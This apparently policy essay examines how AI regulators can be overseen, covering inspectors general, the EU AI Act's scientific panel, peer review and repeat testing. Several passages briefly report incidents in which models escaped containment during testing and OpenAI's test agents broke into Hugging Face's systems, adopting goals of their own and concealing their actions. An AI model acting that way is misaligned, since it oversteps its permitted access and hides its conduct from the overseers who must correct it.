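An inspector general works inside a government department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head, and can demand records and interview staff. An inspector general's investigation revealed to the public that oil-platform inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from companies. Finding gifts and undeclared job offers takes investigators and accountants rather than AI researchers, so a government can start looking for regulatory capture immediately.

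The European Ombudsman provides a similar check on the European Commission. Four civil society organisations complained about an alleged conflict of interest in the Commission's appointment of a special envoy for industrial AI (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). Investigators can examine such a complaint without testing a model. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and make recommendations but can't overrule it.

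A public auditor can usefully criticise a regulator's prediction models, but it needs specialists to do so. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office examined the Federal Reserve's stress tests and made 15 recommendations. It concluded that the Fed managed the risks of its individual models better than the risks of the whole system of models, in which several small errors might combine into a large one.

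Inspectors general are vulnerable to political control. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. The head of the GAO is more independent, because he or she serves for 15 years and only Congress can remove him or her. But the GAO can't order an agency to do anything, because the Supreme Court doesn't allow an official whom Congress can remove to carry out the law.

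### Europe's scientific panel

The EU AI Act gives outside scientists a formal way to warn its regulator. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a panel of 60 experts in June. They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities, according to the Commission. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). The Commission can then designate the model as a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*).

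The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the EU's scientific panel on AI. Members must publish their interests and can't work for an AI company in any way that could affect their independence. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it, but that period starts only once the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information.

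To request a company's documents, the panel member leading the task needs the support of a third of the panel (20 people). The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary. Only that member and the two colleagues assigned to the task may read any documents the company hands over. An alert based on those documents would need 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who hadn't read them.

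These rules equip the panel to watch companies better than it can watch the AI Office. The office helps to run the panel's secretariat and controls the panel's access to information. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before acting on an alert, but the regulation doesn't require it to inform the board when it closes one. If the office ignored a good warning, the public might not find out. Publishing a short notice of each alert and the reason for closing it would partly fix this, and the notice could leave out the technical details.

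The panel has a short record. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the AI Office gained full powers. But the panel didn't exist for the first ten months of that period. Since a special meeting in October 2026, its members have contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries about models that escaped containment at OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work but mentions no alert.

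The law may limit what even a good alert can achieve. Euronews reports in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the incidents have raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. An open letter that Uuk summarises says the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing and test results.

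### Review by other countries

Since 1999 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has sent teams to assess countries' financial systems and, in many cases, their supervisors. The teams, which often include current or former supervisors from other countries, grade the local agency against international principles on matters such as independence, staff and legal powers. The countries with the most important financial systems must accept regular assessments. The reviewers have the necessary expertise, and the minister responsible for the agency can't dismiss them.

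But foreign reviewers can make the same mistakes as the local regulator. In 2006 the IMF judged the outlook for Ireland's financial system to be positive. Two years later the Irish government had to guarantee the debts of the country's largest banks. The reviewers and the Irish supervisors had both put too much trust in banks that looked healthy during a property boom.

Reviews put more pressure on regulators when a bad grade has consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation regulators. When it downgraded Mexico's in May 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add new flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. That gave the Mexican government a strong reason to fix the problems. It also gave American officials power over foreign competitors, so these ratings aren't free of political control either.

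AISI and CAISI could review each other fairly easily, since they have tested a Chinese model together. A visiting team could read transcripts, rerun a few tests and ask whether a minister had changed a report. But the White House has interrupted AISI's access to American models once, and neither government is likely to show the other all its weapons tests. The agencies may also go easy on each other, since each reviewer will later be reviewed.

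An international panel avoids that exchange of favours. The United Nations has created one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) presents the panel's first brief, on an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that basic security practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. A similar study of AISI's accident in July would test whether the panel is equally willing to examine a government.

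### When the evidence has to stay secret

Anyone who oversees a regulator needs evidence, but publishing all of it could help attackers and let companies train their models on the test questions. An agency that keeps everything secret, however, can hide regulatory capture, political interference and bad tests as easily as weapon details.

Some secrecy is unnecessary. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, but the Federation of American Scientists objects that the order sets no public criteria for choosing them. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. An attacker would gain little from learning that a power company qualifies because it runs an electricity grid, but a rejected company could use the criteria to check whether officials had treated it fairly.

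Delayed publication works for evidence that becomes less dangerous with time. An agency could publish each hacking test a year after using it, once the flaws had been repaired. By then, at AISI's estimated rate, models could handle tasks about six times as long, so the old test would reveal little about how to pass the current one. The agency would have to keep building replacements, and AISI's hardest test took five months to build. Delay doesn't work for evidence about biological or chemical weapons, because a recipe for a nerve agent will be just as dangerous in ten years.

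The public also needs assurance that nobody changed the results during the delay. On the day it finishes a test, the agency can publish a hash of the report, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can work out the report's contents from the hash, provided the agency adds some random text to the file so that outsiders can't check their guesses. When the agency releases the report a year later, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether the report is the original. This lets people detect later tampering, but not a poor test or a result changed before the hash was made.

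Reviewers with clearance to see secret material can read everything at once. They suit weapons tests, but few people have both the clearance and the necessary skill. For example, Senate Intelligence Committee staff read millions of pages of secret documents while investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners, and in 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages that contradicted much of what the CIA had said. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly searched computers that the committee's staff were using. The reviewers succeeded partly because they worked for Congress and could get a summary published. This would have been much harder for reviewers whose clearance and salary depended on the agency.

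Repeat testing by a second body gives outsiders a check without making the test public. The second team examines the same model with its own tasks and tools, and publishes at least whether it agrees with the first. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if no known test can reveal the ability in 10% of cases, and each team still misses it 20% of the time overall, both will miss it about 11% of the time. A second team is still worth having, but it should use different methods and, ideally, people with different backgrounds. Europe's AI Office has begun to consider who should qualify as an outside tester, and has published a workshop report on testers' expertise and independence (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

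Of the three approaches, only repeat testing is likely to catch an honest mistake before a model's release. It also takes the most resources, because it needs a second set of testers, more of the company's time and another copy of the dangerous results to guard.

### Applying the devices to one agency

The table gives a rough judgment of how much each device helps against each kind of failure.

| Device | Capture | Political control | Mistakes | Expertise the watcher needs |
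|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating builder from judge | Strong | Weak | Some | Very little |
| Protection from dismissal | Weak | Strong where lawful | Weak | Very little |
| Legislature's own experts | Some | Strong | Some | Enough to question testers |
| Courts | Weak | Strong if someone can sue | Some, mainly wrongful blocks | Supplied by each side |
| Auditors and inspectors general | Strong | Some | Some | Investigators, plus specialists for tests |
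| Outside scientists | Some | Some | Strong if they see the evidence | High |
| Review by other countries | Some | Some | Some | High |
| Repeat testing by a second body | Some | Strong if it has a different boss | Strong | As high as the testers' |

An agency that tests private models, licenses them and builds its own would be judging its competitors, and perhaps licensing its own product. The government should first move the builders to a separate laboratory. It should also separate the testers from the licensing officials, so that anyone reviewing a licensing decision can compare it with the test result. In the United States, this separation might also let Congress protect the testers from dismissal, even though the licensing officials would have to answer to the president.

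Suppose the law bars licences for models that complete more than 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and the testers measure 12%. The company persuades a friendly official to leave out the hardest tasks its model solved, and the reported score falls to 8%. An auditor with access to the original records could find the change without knowing much about hacking. If a minister ordered the change instead, an inspector general whom the minister could dismiss at will might hesitate to report it. The legislature's experts would be better placed to report it, provided they had a right to see the original result.

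An honest mistake is harder to find. Suppose the testers use poor tools and really do measure 8%. The records are in order, nobody has broken a rule, and the company has no reason to sue. Only someone who tests the model again, or knows enough to doubt the tools, is likely to notice.

A second team of perhaps 20 people couldn't repeat all the agency's work, but it could wait until the agency had filed 100 results and then choose 20 at random to repeat. If five of the 100 were wrong, and the team recognised every error it came across, it would have a 68% chance of finding at least one. Repeating 30 would raise the chance to 84%. If the team repeated 20, an official who had falsified a single result would have a 20% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be more than five times what the official stood to gain to deter them.

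The agency could in turn repeat a few of the second team's tests, so that each checks the other. The second team should report to the legislature rather than to the minister in charge of the agency, who could otherwise silence both.
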